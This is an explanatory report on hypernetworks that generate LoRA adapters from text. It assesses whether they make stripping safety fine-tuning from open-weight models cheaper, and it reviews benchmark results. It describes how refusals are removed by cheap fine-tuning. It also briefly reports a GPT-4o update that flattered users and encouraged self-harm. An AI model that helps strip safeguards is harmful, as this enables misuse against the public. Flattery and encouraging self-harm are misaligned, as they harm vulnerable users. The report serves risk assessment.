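# Text-conditioned weight generators and safety fine-tuning as a barrier to misuse of released models

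## Safety fine-tuning, low-rank adapters and the question of cost

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's safety policies. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, can retrain the model and undo its safety fine-tuning. Text-conditioned weight generators, a newer invention, are neural networks that take a written description or a document and output a small change to a language model's weights. They might make undoing safety fine-tuning easier or possible for more people, but they might change very little if it is already easy.

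### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models open source, though most developers don't release the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, ranks release options by how open they are. The most closed models are unavailable to outsiders. Successively more open options let people use a model through an app or an API (an interface for sending requests from other software), fine-tune it through the company's interface, or download its weights. The most open option is to publish the data and code as well.

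The user of a closed model sends text to a company's servers and gets text back. The company can screen both, check who its customers are, ban some of them, and replace the model when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

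Developers can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, and honest users may welcome them, but a filter is a separate program that anyone running the model can leave off. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. "Only" is a little too strong, because they also recommend keeping hazardous material out of the pretraining data, and the resulting gaps in a model's knowledge are also present in the released weights. Among the measures that govern how a model answers a request, though, safety fine-tuning is the main one included in those weights.

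The distinction between open and closed models is less clear when a company sells fine-tuning of a closed model. Researchers have weakened safeguards this way too, as Casper and colleagues point out, but the company still hosts the fine-tuned model and can monitor how customers use it. A weight generator is of little use to ordinary customers of a closed model because they can't access the weights that its output has to modify. Some generators also need the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, which these customers can't access either. If a closed model were stolen, it would be as easy to modify as a published one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025.

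### What safety fine-tuning changes

Typically, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or scores the model's own answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse such requests. Most of the model's knowledge remains. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining and that developers have great difficulty removing it afterward. According to Tse and colleagues, even "unlearning" methods, which aim to erase dangerous knowledge, have tended to obscure it instead.

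A person who undoes safety fine-tuning does not have to teach the model anything dangerous, because the model already has the abilities and was only trained to refuse to use them. Tse and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards, and they cite evidence that the gap widens as models get larger.

Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's refusals, even when nobody intends it. This matters for weight generators because most of their users will want an adapter for some innocent task and will have no reason to check what else it changed.

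### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which for a large model means a great deal of memory and a new file as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and learns a correction to it:

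W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is chosen to be far smaller than d or k, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but B and A together contain far fewer numbers than W. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

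A worked example gives a sense of the size. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters in 32 layers, and someone attaches rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices of each layer. (Both belong to the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another.) Let the query matrix be 4096 by 4096 and the value matrix 4096 by 1024. The sums for one layer are:

- query matrix: 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers
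- value matrix: 8 × (4096 + 1024) = 40,960 numbers
- together: 106,496 numbers

Over 32 layers, the adapter has about 3.4 million numbers, or 0.05% as many as the model. The two matrices it modifies hold about 21 million weights in each layer, so it changes all of them using roughly 0.5% as many numbers. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up 7 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model.

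Hu and colleagues measured the savings on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. At rank 4, again on the query and value matrices, the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

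The user can keep the adapter as a separate file and load it when needed, or add BA to W and save the result as an ordinary model that runs at the original speed. Anyone who has the adapter can subtract BA to recover W.

### Hypernetworks and weight generators

An adapter is also small enough for another neural network to produce directly. Its 3.4 million numbers are a manageable output, whereas the full model's seven billion would be unwieldy.

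A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. The name comes from *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016), which traces the idea back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on "fast weights" in the early 1990s. In one of the paper's experiments, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated 12,544 of the weights in a handwritten-digit classifier from a code of four numbers. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for the same network trained in the usual way.

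That four-number code was learned during training and meant nothing to a human reader. Later researchers replaced it with other kinds of input, and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists task descriptions among them. An early example is *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021), whose hypernetwork turned a written description into adapters, which are small modules inserted into a language model. These adapters were of an older type than LoRA.

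A current text-conditioned weight generator takes a description or document and outputs the matrices A and B for one particular base model, the frozen model to which the adapter attaches. It does this in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network), without training on examples at that point.

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a generator for task descriptions. Its successor for whole documents, *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), produces an adapter in under a second. Both come from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *vSFT* (2026) names two attractions of the approach. People can store and edit an adapter as plain text and turn it into weights only when they need it, and they can get an adapter for a new task without further training. The generator is trained once beforehand on many tasks or documents, in a phase called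 meta-training.

### What "costly to reverse" can mean

Safety fine-tuning has never been an absolute barrier. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at best make removing them difficult. How difficult it is depends on whether one measures the data, computation, skill or time required, or the need to repeat the work for each new model. Weight generators affect some of these much more than others.

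Ordinary fine-tuning needs a set of examples of the desired behaviour, and with too few the model may overfit, learning the examples and little else. A text-conditioned generator needs only text. This would be a large change if collecting data were what stopped people from removing safeguards, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether data is much of an obstacle.

A generated adapter saves the user computation, but fine-tuning already takes little. Casper and colleagues estimate that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, the attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models are an exception because they need expensive hardware just to run. A generated adapter does not remove that expense, since the user still has to run the base model.

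Skill is where generators look most consequential on paper. Fine-tuning is sensitive to settings that a novice will not know how to choose. Sakana AI's *Text-to-LoRA* announcement presents the system as a step towards letting non-technical users specialize a model in plain language. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers:

- ordinary users, who change no weights and depend on tools that others have made
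- skilled developers, with a single server and the public LoRA software
- professional teams, who can fine-tune a whole model
- actors with the money, data and expertise of a model developer

A weight generator that worked on safety behaviour could give ordinary users some of the abilities of a professional team. But only one group needs the skill to strip the safeguards from a model, because if it publishes the result, any ordinary user can download it.

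The time saved by generating adapters matters a good deal to a company that wants a new one for every customer or document, but much less to someone who wants one unsafe model to keep, because conventional fine-tuning would take them perhaps an afternoon longer.

A LoRA adapter fits one base model, so fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new release. Until recently, each generator also worked with only one base model, of at most 14 billion parameters. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) designed a generator that shares about nine tenths of its parameters across all base models and has thin layers at either end to fit it to a particular model. After training it on five small models, they moved it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The move took roughly three days on 64 H200 chips, or about 4,600 chip-hours.

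That is far less than starting from scratch, and each later adapter takes only one forward pass. But it is far more than the minutes of fine-tuning in the estimate above, although the target model here was unusually large. Someone who wants a single adapter for a new model would do better to train it directly. A generator is more useful when many adapters are wanted, or when someone else has already done the meta-training and published the result. Devine and colleagues have so far trained theirs only to store documents in weights, so the figure is not yet evidence about refusals.

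### Reversing safety training and reproducing it

Weight generators could in principle reverse safety fine-tuning, making a model stop refusing, or reproduce it, giving safe behaviour to a model that lacks it or has lost it through later changes. A result about one is weak evidence about the other.

Developers of generators have themselves mentioned reproduction as a use. Companies that deploy chatbots often put long safety instructions before every conversation. Charakorn and colleagues, in their paper on documents, call such prompts prime candidates for moving into the weights, where the model would follow them without processing them each time. If a generator did this well, a business that had damaged an open-weight model's ability to refuse harmful requests while customizing it might repair that ability cheaply.

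An adapter like that would help people who want the safeguard, but it would not stop anyone else, because a separate file is no harder to leave off than a filter. A developer could merge the adapter into the weights before release and keep the adapter file private so that nobody could subtract it. The merged safeguard would then face the same attacks as any other safety fine-tuning, and experiments would be needed to show whether it resists them as well.

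### The marginal effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the marginal risk of an open release as how much it adds to the risk society already faces from existing models and other technologies. Weight generators, as a new tool for modifying models, should be judged the same way, by how much risk they add to that already posed by LoRA software, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the thousands of published models whose makers have disabled the safeguards.

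An experiment in which a generated adapter makes a model stop refusing shows, on its own, only that generated adapters can remove refusals, as ordinary fine-tuning already could. To measure the marginal effect, the experimenter would also have to train an ordinary adapter for the same base model and compare the two on how many refusals disappear, how much of the model's general ability survives, and how much data, computing and expertise each required. According to Tse and colleagues, comparisons with a baseline are rare even for whole models.

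The baseline can also change. It is low now because modest amounts of fine-tuning have mostly been enough to undo safety training. If developers found a way to make fine-tuning attacks slow and expensive, a generator that got past the new defence would matter far more than one does today. Even if the marginal effect is small, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. The report also notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. A generator might remove the need for skill, but users can already avoid that need by downloading a model that someone else has modified.

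## How a generator turns text into a weight change

*PRISP* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, writes a weight generator for task descriptions as a function:

{(A₁, B₁), …, (A_L, B_L)} = H(t)

Here t is the text, H is the hypernetwork and L is the number of layers that receive an adapter.

*SHINE* (2026), which introduced one of the newer generators, gives three reasons why H is hard to build. H must understand language well enough to turn a text into precise numbers, output a great many of them even at low rank, and run quickly, because otherwise the user might as well fine-tune. Designers have handled these difficulties quite differently, depending on the kind of text they expected users to supply.

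### Starting from a task description

Text-to-LoRA takes a short description of a task. *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reproduces one for mathematical word problems. It asks for careful reading and systematic work through the data, and contains no worked problem. The system turns such a description into an adapter in three steps:

1. An existing embedding model converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values.
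2. The generator joins this vector to two others, one standing for the type of matrix that the adapter will modify (query or value, say) and one for the layer in which that matrix sits. These two vectors start out meaningless and acquire useful values during meta-training.
3. A small feed-forward network, the plainest kind of neural network, takes the joined vector and outputs A and B for that one matrix.

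Repeating the last two steps for every matrix and layer gives the whole adapter. Because the same network is used for all of them, the generator can stay small. The example adapter from the previous section has 3.4 million numbers. If the generator's last hidden layer has 512 units, outputting the whole adapter at once would require 512 × 3.4 million weights in the output layer alone, or about 1.7 billion. Outputting A and B for one query matrix at a time requires 512 × 65,536, or about 34 million.

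Even then, as Charakorn and colleagues point out, most of the generator's parameters are in the output layer. They therefore built three versions that differ in how much comes out at once. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* gives their sizes:

- The large version, with 55 million parameters, outputs A and B together.
- The medium version, with 34 million, uses one output layer for both matrices.
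- The small version, with 5 million, outputs a single rank at a time, meaning one row of A or one column of B.

In the example, a row of A for the query matrix has 4,096 numbers, so the output layer shrinks to about 2 million weights. But for a rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of 32 layers, the small version has to process 1,024 joined vectors (32 × 2 × 2 × 8), compared with 64 for the large version. Charakorn and colleagues process all the vectors in one batch, so both versions need only a single forward pass.

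*LatentSkill* (2026) notes that this design is limited because it does not explicitly model how the layers interact. The network computes the correction for layer 20 without any information about the correction for layer 19, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the layers together. All the information the network receives about the task also has to fit into one description vector, which can identify a kind of task but has little room for the contents of a long report.

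### Starting from example prompts

In *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave their generator a batch of prompts from the new task, without the answers, instead of a description. They reasoned that a LoRA adapter is a function of its training data, and that a sample from a dataset identifies the dataset. The batch has 128 prompts for common-sense questions, 64 for mathematics or coding, and 32 for questions about images.

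A small text encoder called Sentence-BERT turns each prompt into a table of numbers, with one row for each token (a word or part of a word). The tables are stacked into a block. A decoder passes this block through a series of convolutions, which slide small learned filters across the numbers and combine neighbouring ones. Each stage changes the block's dimensions, until they match the adapter's. The adapter must also be a regular block for this to work, so Liang and colleagues cut each layer's weights into segments of equal size and pad the gaps. The decoder produces the matrices for all the layers together and needs no separate vector to indicate the current layer.

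Liang and colleagues replaced their text encoder, Sentence-BERT, with GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word the same vector whatever its context, and the results barely changed. The system failed when they used a far larger language model as the encoder, possibly because the model's size left room for fewer prompts at each step. Adding the answers to the prompts also made the results much worse in the common-sense tests, where the answers are mostly bare option letters. These look alike in every dataset and make the datasets harder to tell apart.

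So it seems the generator mainly needs to recognise what sort of task the prompts come from, a weaker requirement than the grasp of language that *SHINE* calls for. But these tests covered only seven datasets of common-sense questions, and telling those apart is probably much easier than following a detailed instruction.

### Starting from a document

Charakorn and colleagues later tried Text-to-LoRA on documents, but it did poorly, which they attributed to its narrow training data. In their second system, Doc-to-LoRA, the frozen base model processes the document once, and the generator receives its activations, one vector per token at each layer. These vectors already represent the meaning of the text, so the generator does not have to learn language from scratch.

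The activations grow with the document, whereas A and B must have a fixed shape. Doc-to-LoRA gets from one to the other by cross-attention, in a form that comes from an earlier architecture called the Perceiver. For an adapter of rank r, the generator has r learned query vectors, the same ones for every document. The network compares each query with the activations of all the tokens, gives the tokens weights according to how well they match, and takes a weighted average. The result is always r vectors, whether the document has 50 tokens or 5,000:

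U_l = CrossAttention(Q, Z_{l−1})

Here Z_{l−1} contains the activations that enter layer l, Q contains the r queries, and U_l contains the r resulting vectors. Two output layers specific to layer l turn each vector in U_l into one row of A and one column of B.

The base model in the main experiments was Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google whose activations have 2,304 numbers per token. A 1,000-token document produces 2.3 million numbers at each layer. Eight rounds of cross-attention condense them into eight vectors of 512 numbers, which become a rank-8 adapter for the last matrix in each layer's feed-forward block. The generator has 309 million trainable parameters, more than five times as many as the largest Text-to-LoRA.

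For a longer document, Doc-to-LoRA divides the text into K chunks of equal size, of about 8,000 tokens in these experiments, and generates a rank-8 adapter for each. It then joins the adapters along the rank dimension, which means stacking the A matrices on top of one another and placing the B matrices side by side. Multiplying out gives

BA = B⁽¹⁾A⁽¹⁾ + B⁽²⁾A⁽²⁾ + … + B⁽ᴷ⁾A⁽ᴷ⁾

The correction for the whole document is therefore the sum of the corrections for its chunks, and three chunks produce an adapter of rank 24. The generator's output layers stay the same size however long the document is. But the generator processes each chunk separately, so it cannot connect a statement in the first chunk with one in the third. Only the base model can do that, when it answers a question with the combined adapter loaded.

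Training on several chunks per document from the start was unstable, so Charakorn and colleagues first trained the generator for 80,000 steps with one chunk per document. They then trained it for another 20,000 steps with about half the documents split into two to eight chunks.

### What the generator learns to match

Meta-training needs a measure of how good a generated adapter is, and that measure determines what data the generator's makers have to collect.

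Reconstruction training compares the generated adapter with one that already exists. If φ stands for the generator's own parameters and ω_t for the numbers in an adapter that someone has already trained on task t, the aim is to

minimize over φ: the average over tasks of ‖H_φ(t) − ω_t‖²

Reconstruction training minimizes the squared distance between the weights the generator produces and those of a finished adapter. Liang and colleagues train their generator this way, and Charakorn and colleagues also tried it for Text-to-LoRA. The base model doesn't have to run while the generator trains, but the training data pair texts with finished adapters, which must be trained first. Charakorn and colleagues began with nine adapters and later compressed hundreds into one generator. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on one to seven datasets for each kind of task, saved adapters repeatedly during training,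 and paired them with random batches of prompts from the same dataset.

The variety of the training adapters affects how well a generator handles new datasets. When Liang and colleagues trained a generator on adapters from six common-sense datasets, the adapters it produced for a seventh clearly outperformed the training adapters on that dataset. A generator trained on adapters from only two datasets hardly improved on its training adapters. Liang and colleagues suggest that future generators could learn from adapters that people have already posted online.

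The weakness of reconstruction is that it measures distance between numbers and not between behaviours. Many different pairs of matrices give exactly the same correction, because for any invertible r × r matrix M,

(BM)(M⁻¹A) = BA

A generator could therefore output a perfect correction and still receive a large penalty because it split the correction into A and B differently. Conversely, Liang and colleagues found an adapter that was close in weight space to the one tuned for a test dataset but scored 19.1% on it, compared with 40.7% for the tuned adapter.

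End-to-end training avoids this by judging the answers of the adapted model. Let D_t be a set of inputs x and correct answers y for task t, and let θ be the frozen weights of the base model. The objective is to

minimize over φ: the average over tasks t and examples (x, y) in D_t of −log p_{θ+H_φ(t)}(y | x)

The subscript on p means the base model runs with the generated adapter added. At each step, the generator produces an adapter, the adapted model processes x, and the algorithm measures the probability the model gave to the correct answer. It then works backward through the frozen base model to find how the adapter should have differed, and updates only the generator. Each step takes more computation than a reconstruction step because the base model has to run.

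End-to-end training requires descriptions and labelled examples, but no finished adapters. Charakorn and colleagues trained Text-to-LoRA on 479 tasks from a public collection, with 128 examples of each, or about 61,000 pairs, according to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*. A user of the trained generator supplies only a description. The researchers found that end-to-end training generalized better than reconstruction to tasks outside the training set. One explanation, which The Decoder attributes to them, is that end-to-end training groups similar tasks together more effectively.

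Doc-to-LoRA uses context distillation, which needs neither finished adapters nor labelled answers. The base model plays two parts. As the "teacher" it answers a question x with the document c in its prompt, and as the "student" it answers the same question without the document but with the generated adapter. Meta-training makes the student's answers resemble the teacher's:

minimize over φ: the average over c, x and y of KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

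Here p is the base model and p′ is the same model with the adapter H_φ(c) added. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outcomes y, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

Suppose a document implies that a meeting is on Tuesday. With the document in its prompt, the base model assigns Tuesday a probability of 0.9 and Wednesday 0.1. The adapted model assigns each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and it falls to zero once the adapted model also assigns 0.9 and 0.1. End-to-end training with "Tuesday" as the correct answer would keep pushing the probability of Tuesday towards 1. Distillation preserves the base model's uncertainty, and Charakorn and colleagues think this is why it did better than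 end-to-end training in their comparison on half-trained versions of Doc-to-LoRA.

Ordinary context distillation uses this objective to train a separate adapter for each document, which took the researchers more than 100 seconds for a short passage. Doc-to-LoRA moves that work into meta-training. The training set contained about 3.2 million texts, most of them from a public collection of educational web pages. For each web page, a larger model wrote ten questions with suggested answers, and the researchers kept only the questions. Gemma 2 2B then answered each question with the text in its context, and the researchers recorded its scores for the 16 most likely tokens at each position. The generator learned to match these scores.

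All of this is cheap to collect because it needs only text and models that are free to download. The main expense is computation, which takes about five days on eight H200 chips, or 960 chip-hours. The generator is trained to match what the base model does with the text in its prompt, so it would also learn to reproduce any refusals that the text provokes.

Every question in this training set was about the accompanying text, so the generator had no examples of questions that the adapter should leave unaffected. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that it therefore learned to produce adapters as if every later question would concern the document. When they gave the generator irrelevant text instead of the passage a question was about, the adapted model answered markedly worse than the base model did with the same irrelevant text in its prompt. They expect mixing unrelated questions into the training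 data to help. The result suggests that even an innocent adapter might disturb a model's refusals, because the training objective did not require the generator to preserve behaviour outside the topic.

### From dialects to agents

Hypernetworks had been producing adapters for several years before Text-to-LoRA. *MoEGen* (2026) mentions HyperFormer (2021), which generated adapters for a set of tasks; Hyperdecoders (2022), which generated them for individual inputs; and HyperLoRA (2023), which generated them for dialects. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* describes a 2021 system that generated adapters from written task descriptions. Its makers fine-tuned the main model on all the training tasks before training the hypernetwork to specialize it, whereas today's designers usually keep the base model frozen throughout.

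TAGI, the system in *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024), already had most of the parts of later generators. Its encoder came from the language model itself and processed a task description together with a few demonstrations. Cross-attention combined the encoder's output with other information, and a two-layer network for each layer of the model produced the LoRA matrices. The paper reports that the system was trained to match the correct labels, the output scores of models fine-tuned on each task, and those models' adapter parameters, which combines reconstruction with training on answers.

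A few months later, *Instant Transformer Adaption via HyperLoRA* (Charakorn et al., 2024) presented an early, workshop version of Text-to-LoRA. This version was called HyperLoRA, the same name as the dialect system.

In Generative Adapter (2025), Chen and colleagues generated adapters from longer contexts. They trained the generator to predict the next token, first on general text and then on curated questions and answers. Charakorn and colleagues, who compared it with Doc-to-LoRA, say this training taught it to give shorter answers with fewer of the right facts.

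*SHINE* appeared in the same month as Doc-to-LoRA and extracts information from the base model differently. According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), SHINE appends a fixed number of learned "memory tokens" to the text and adds a trained adapter to the base model while the model processes them. The activations at those tokens form a fixed-length summary, which the hypernetwork converts into weights. *Encode Once, Answer Many* presents CLIK, a generator that is also trained by context distillation but produces the matrices for all layers jointly, whereas Doc-to-LoRA treats the layers independently.

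Later in 2026, researchers began to generate adapters from texts about how a model should act. *LatentSkill* converts written skills for agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) and lets the user strengthen or weaken a skill by scaling the adapter. *Parametric Skills* (2026) does something similar for software engineering. It starts with *SHINE*'s training procedure and adds three stages. In *vSFT*, a supervisor comments in words on an agent's work, and the generator uses the comments to update the agent's weights repeatedly while it is in use. Skills and feedback are closer to safety fine-tuning than documents are, because they also concern what a model does and not only what it knows, but none of these systems targeted refusals.

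Generated adapters also differ in structure from fine-tuned ones. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and *SHINE* with adapters fine-tuned on the same kind of material. The generated adapters concentrate their effect in fewer directions in weight space, and those for different documents point in similar directions, whereas fine-tuned adapters for different documents have almost nothing in common. A result about the safety effects of one kind may therefore not hold for the other.

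### Why a generator fits one base model

The most obvious reason is the size of the matrices. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a generator that has two output layers for every matrix it modifies. If h is the vector that summarizes the text, they compute

A = tanh(W_A h) and B = tanh(W_B h)

and then arrange the results into matrices. (The function tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1.) For a matrix with k columns and d rows, W_A must have r × k rows and W_B must have d × r. A base model with wider matrices needs output layers of a different size, and one with more layers needs more of them.

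Matching dimensions alone would not make an adapter work on another model. An adapter is a correction to particular weights, and two separately trained models can represent the same concept differently even if they share an architecture. A correction that strengthens a behaviour in one might have an unrelated effect in the other. The generator has learned its corrections from one model's adapters or answers, and its training doesn't relate them to any other model.

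Doc-to-LoRA also depends on the base model for its input, because it takes that model's activations as input, but this dependence is easier to loosen. Charakorn and colleagues trained a variant that used activations from a different model, Gemma 3 4B, to generate adapters for Gemma 2 2B. Because Gemma 3 4B can process images, the variant could even pass information about images to Gemma 2 2B, which handles only text. But the adapters fitted only Gemma 2 2B, and a new target model would require repeating the meta-training.

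Drag-and-Drop LLMs works with base models of 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but a generator trained for one size does not work for the other. Liang and colleagues write that the method transfers from the smaller size to the larger. At the larger size, however, they compare the generator with the adapters it was trained on, which were made for models of that size.

Several developers have since tried to build generators that can transfer between models. Zhou (2026) designed a "universal" hypernetwork whose structure does not depend on the target's, but tested it on tasks such as classifying images and news articles, which are far from correcting a pretrained language model with billions of parameters. Internalizer, the document generator by Devine and colleagues whose thin end layers can be refitted to a new model, comes much closer to that.

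The same idea works for tasks. Ramp Labs' *PorTAL*, from the research group of the financial technology company Ramp, splits the generator into a large shared core and a small part for each base model. The core produces matrices Â and B̂ of a standard width, whatever the target. Two linear maps then convert them to the dimensions of the particular model:

A = ÂP_in and B = P_outB̂

To move the core to a new base model, the researchers freeze it and train only these maps and a small vector for each layer. They trained the core on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and moved it to Qwen3-8B and to Gemma-3-4B, a model from a different developer with a different architecture.

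Ramp Labs measures success by "recovered lift", the share of an ordinary LoRA adapter's improvement that the transferred adapter also achieves. Across 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.667 without an adapter, 0.795 with ordinary adapters and 0.792 with transferred ones, a recovered lift of about 98%. For Gemma it was about 94%. When the researchers instead mathematically translated a finished adapter from another model to fit Qwen3-8B, they recovered only 14%, which confirms that an adapter depends closely on its own base model.

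PorTAL does not yet accept text, and Ramp Labs leaves a version that starts from written descriptions to future work. PorTAL instead represents each task by a learned vector of 256 numbers. The experiment used the same 14 tasks on the old and new base models, so it did not test new tasks. Refitting PorTAL to the new model took about 500 labelled examples per task to match the best accuracy of ordinary LoRA training. Cross-model transfer became possible in 2026, but both PorTAL and Internalizer need part of the generator trained on a new base model before they can produce an adapter for it.

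## Benchmark experiments with generated adapters

Researchers have mostly tested generated adapters on ordinary abilities, such as answering exam questions, recalling a document or doing chores in a simulated house. These tests bear on safety only indirectly. A generator that can't match fine-tuning on harmless tasks is unlikely to do better at changing a model's refusals, and the changes that generators make poorly give some idea of where they might fail.

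### Tasks known only from a description

Charakorn and colleagues first tested whether Text-to-LoRA could reproduce existing adapters. Its versions of the nine adapters it was trained on did as well as the originals on the corresponding benchmarks. This shows that a generator can store adapters, but not that it can produce useful new ones.

For unseen tasks, the researchers used the version of the generator trained end to end on 479 tasks. With its adapters, Mistral-7B-Instruct averaged 67.7% across ten reasoning benchmarks, according to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*. For a comparison on eight benchmarks, The Decoder reports 74.0% with generated adapters and 75.8% with ordinary adapters trained on each task.

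The generated adapters reached 98% of the ordinary adapters' score, but that score includes what Mistral could already do without an adapter. If the unadapted model had scored 60%, for example, ordinary training would have added 15.8 points and the generator 14.0, which is 89% as much.

A more revealing comparison is with a single adapter trained on all 479 tasks at once, which averaged 66.3% on the ten benchmarks. That adapter is the same whatever the task, so only the remaining 1.4 points can come from tailoring the adapter to a description. Most of the benefit seems to come from general practice at answering this sort of question. (The Decoder gives the same figure of 66.3% for something else, the average of generators trained end to end, compared with 61.8% for reconstruction training. Either the two results coincide or one of the articles has mislabelled the number.)

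Charakorn and colleagues also tested descriptions that did not match the benchmark. Scores fell, which they take as a sign that the generator tailors its adapters to the text. But even random descriptions can produce reasonable adapters, according to SourcePulse's *text-to-lora by SakanaAI*, a third-party summary of the project's code page. This fits the small gap between the generator and the single shared adapter. A generated adapter seems to consist largely of a general-purpose adjustment, with a smaller part that depends on the description. Anyone hoping to change one particular behaviour by describing it would depend on that smaller part.

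Text-to-LoRA did better on unseen tasks when Charakorn and colleagues trained it on more tasks. *LatentSkill* retrained it on only eight written skills for agents and tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. With the generated adapters, the agent completed 50.7% of the "seen" tasks and 47.8% of the "unseen" tasks, compared with 43.6% and 47.0% without an adapter. On questions that required searching for information, it scored slightly below the unadapted model. A description of a behaviour unlike anything in the training tasks might have just as little effect.

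### The choice of baseline

Liang and colleagues report much larger gains for Drag-and-Drop LLMs, but mostly over a weak baseline. Their best-known result is on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions that usually have four options. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 51.6% of the questions correctly with an adapter from a generator trained on six other common-sense datasets.

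Liang and colleagues compare this score with 39.5%, the average for the adapters used to train the generator. Those adapters were made for the six other datasets, so there was no reason to expect them to do well on ARC-Challenge, and they barely improved on the 38.3% the model scored with no adapter. An adapter trained on ARC-Challenge itself is a fairer comparison. It scored 40.7% after about 75 training steps, still well below the generated adapter, but after 300 steps it scored slightly higher than the generated one.

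The same test on all seven datasets gave the results below. The second column shows roughly what a model would score by guessing among the options.

| Test dataset | Guessing | Adapters from other datasets | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 37.5% | 68.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| PIQA | 50% | 40.5% | 87.9% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 22.4% | 25.9% |
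| BoolQ | 50% | 13.5% | 44.9% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 38.8% | 50.0% |

On HellaSwag, BoolQ and WinoGrande, the generated adapters did about as well as guessing or worse. The adapters from other datasets scored 13.5% on BoolQ, where guessing yes or no would score about 50%. The model was probably answering in the wrong form, perhaps giving the option letters its adapter was trained to produce. Some of the average improvement of 21 points may therefore come from answering in the right form, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than learning a new task.

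Comparisons with the unadapted model are more informative. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the generated adapter scored 66.3% and the unadapted model 64.4%. The adapters used for training averaged 42.9% because fine-tuning on other mathematics datasets had damaged the model's performance. Most of the generated adapter's 23-point lead over them came from avoiding this damage. On a test of mathematics with images, the generated adapter scored 1.6 points higher than the unadapted model.

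On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the generated adapter scored 32.7% with one attempt per problem and 64.1% when a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. The unadapted model scored 32.3%, which can be fairly compared with the 64.1% only if that model also had ten attempts.

Liang and colleagues also claim that their method has up to 12,000 times lower overhead than full fine-tuning. That figure compares one pass through the generator with the 300-step training run on ARC-Challenge, the run that scored slightly higher. Against the 75-step run, the reduction is 2,500-fold. Neither figure includes training the original adapters or the generator.

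### Recalling a document

Charakorn and colleagues tested Doc-to-LoRA on SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions whose answers appear in the text, and measured how many words the model's answers shared with the correct ones. With the generated adapter and no passage, Gemma 2 2B reached 82.5% of its score with the passage in the prompt. In a related test, the answers contained 89% of the correct words with the passage in the prompt, 74% with the adapter alone, and 19% with neither.

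Producing the adapter took under 2 gigabytes of additional memory. Ordinary context distillation with practice questions written by another model took over 40 gigabytes, and its adapters performed worse.

How much worse depends on how many practice questions it gets. On 100 SQuAD examples, Charakorn and colleagues found:

| Method | Share of the score with the passage in the prompt | Time per passage |
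|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 seconds |
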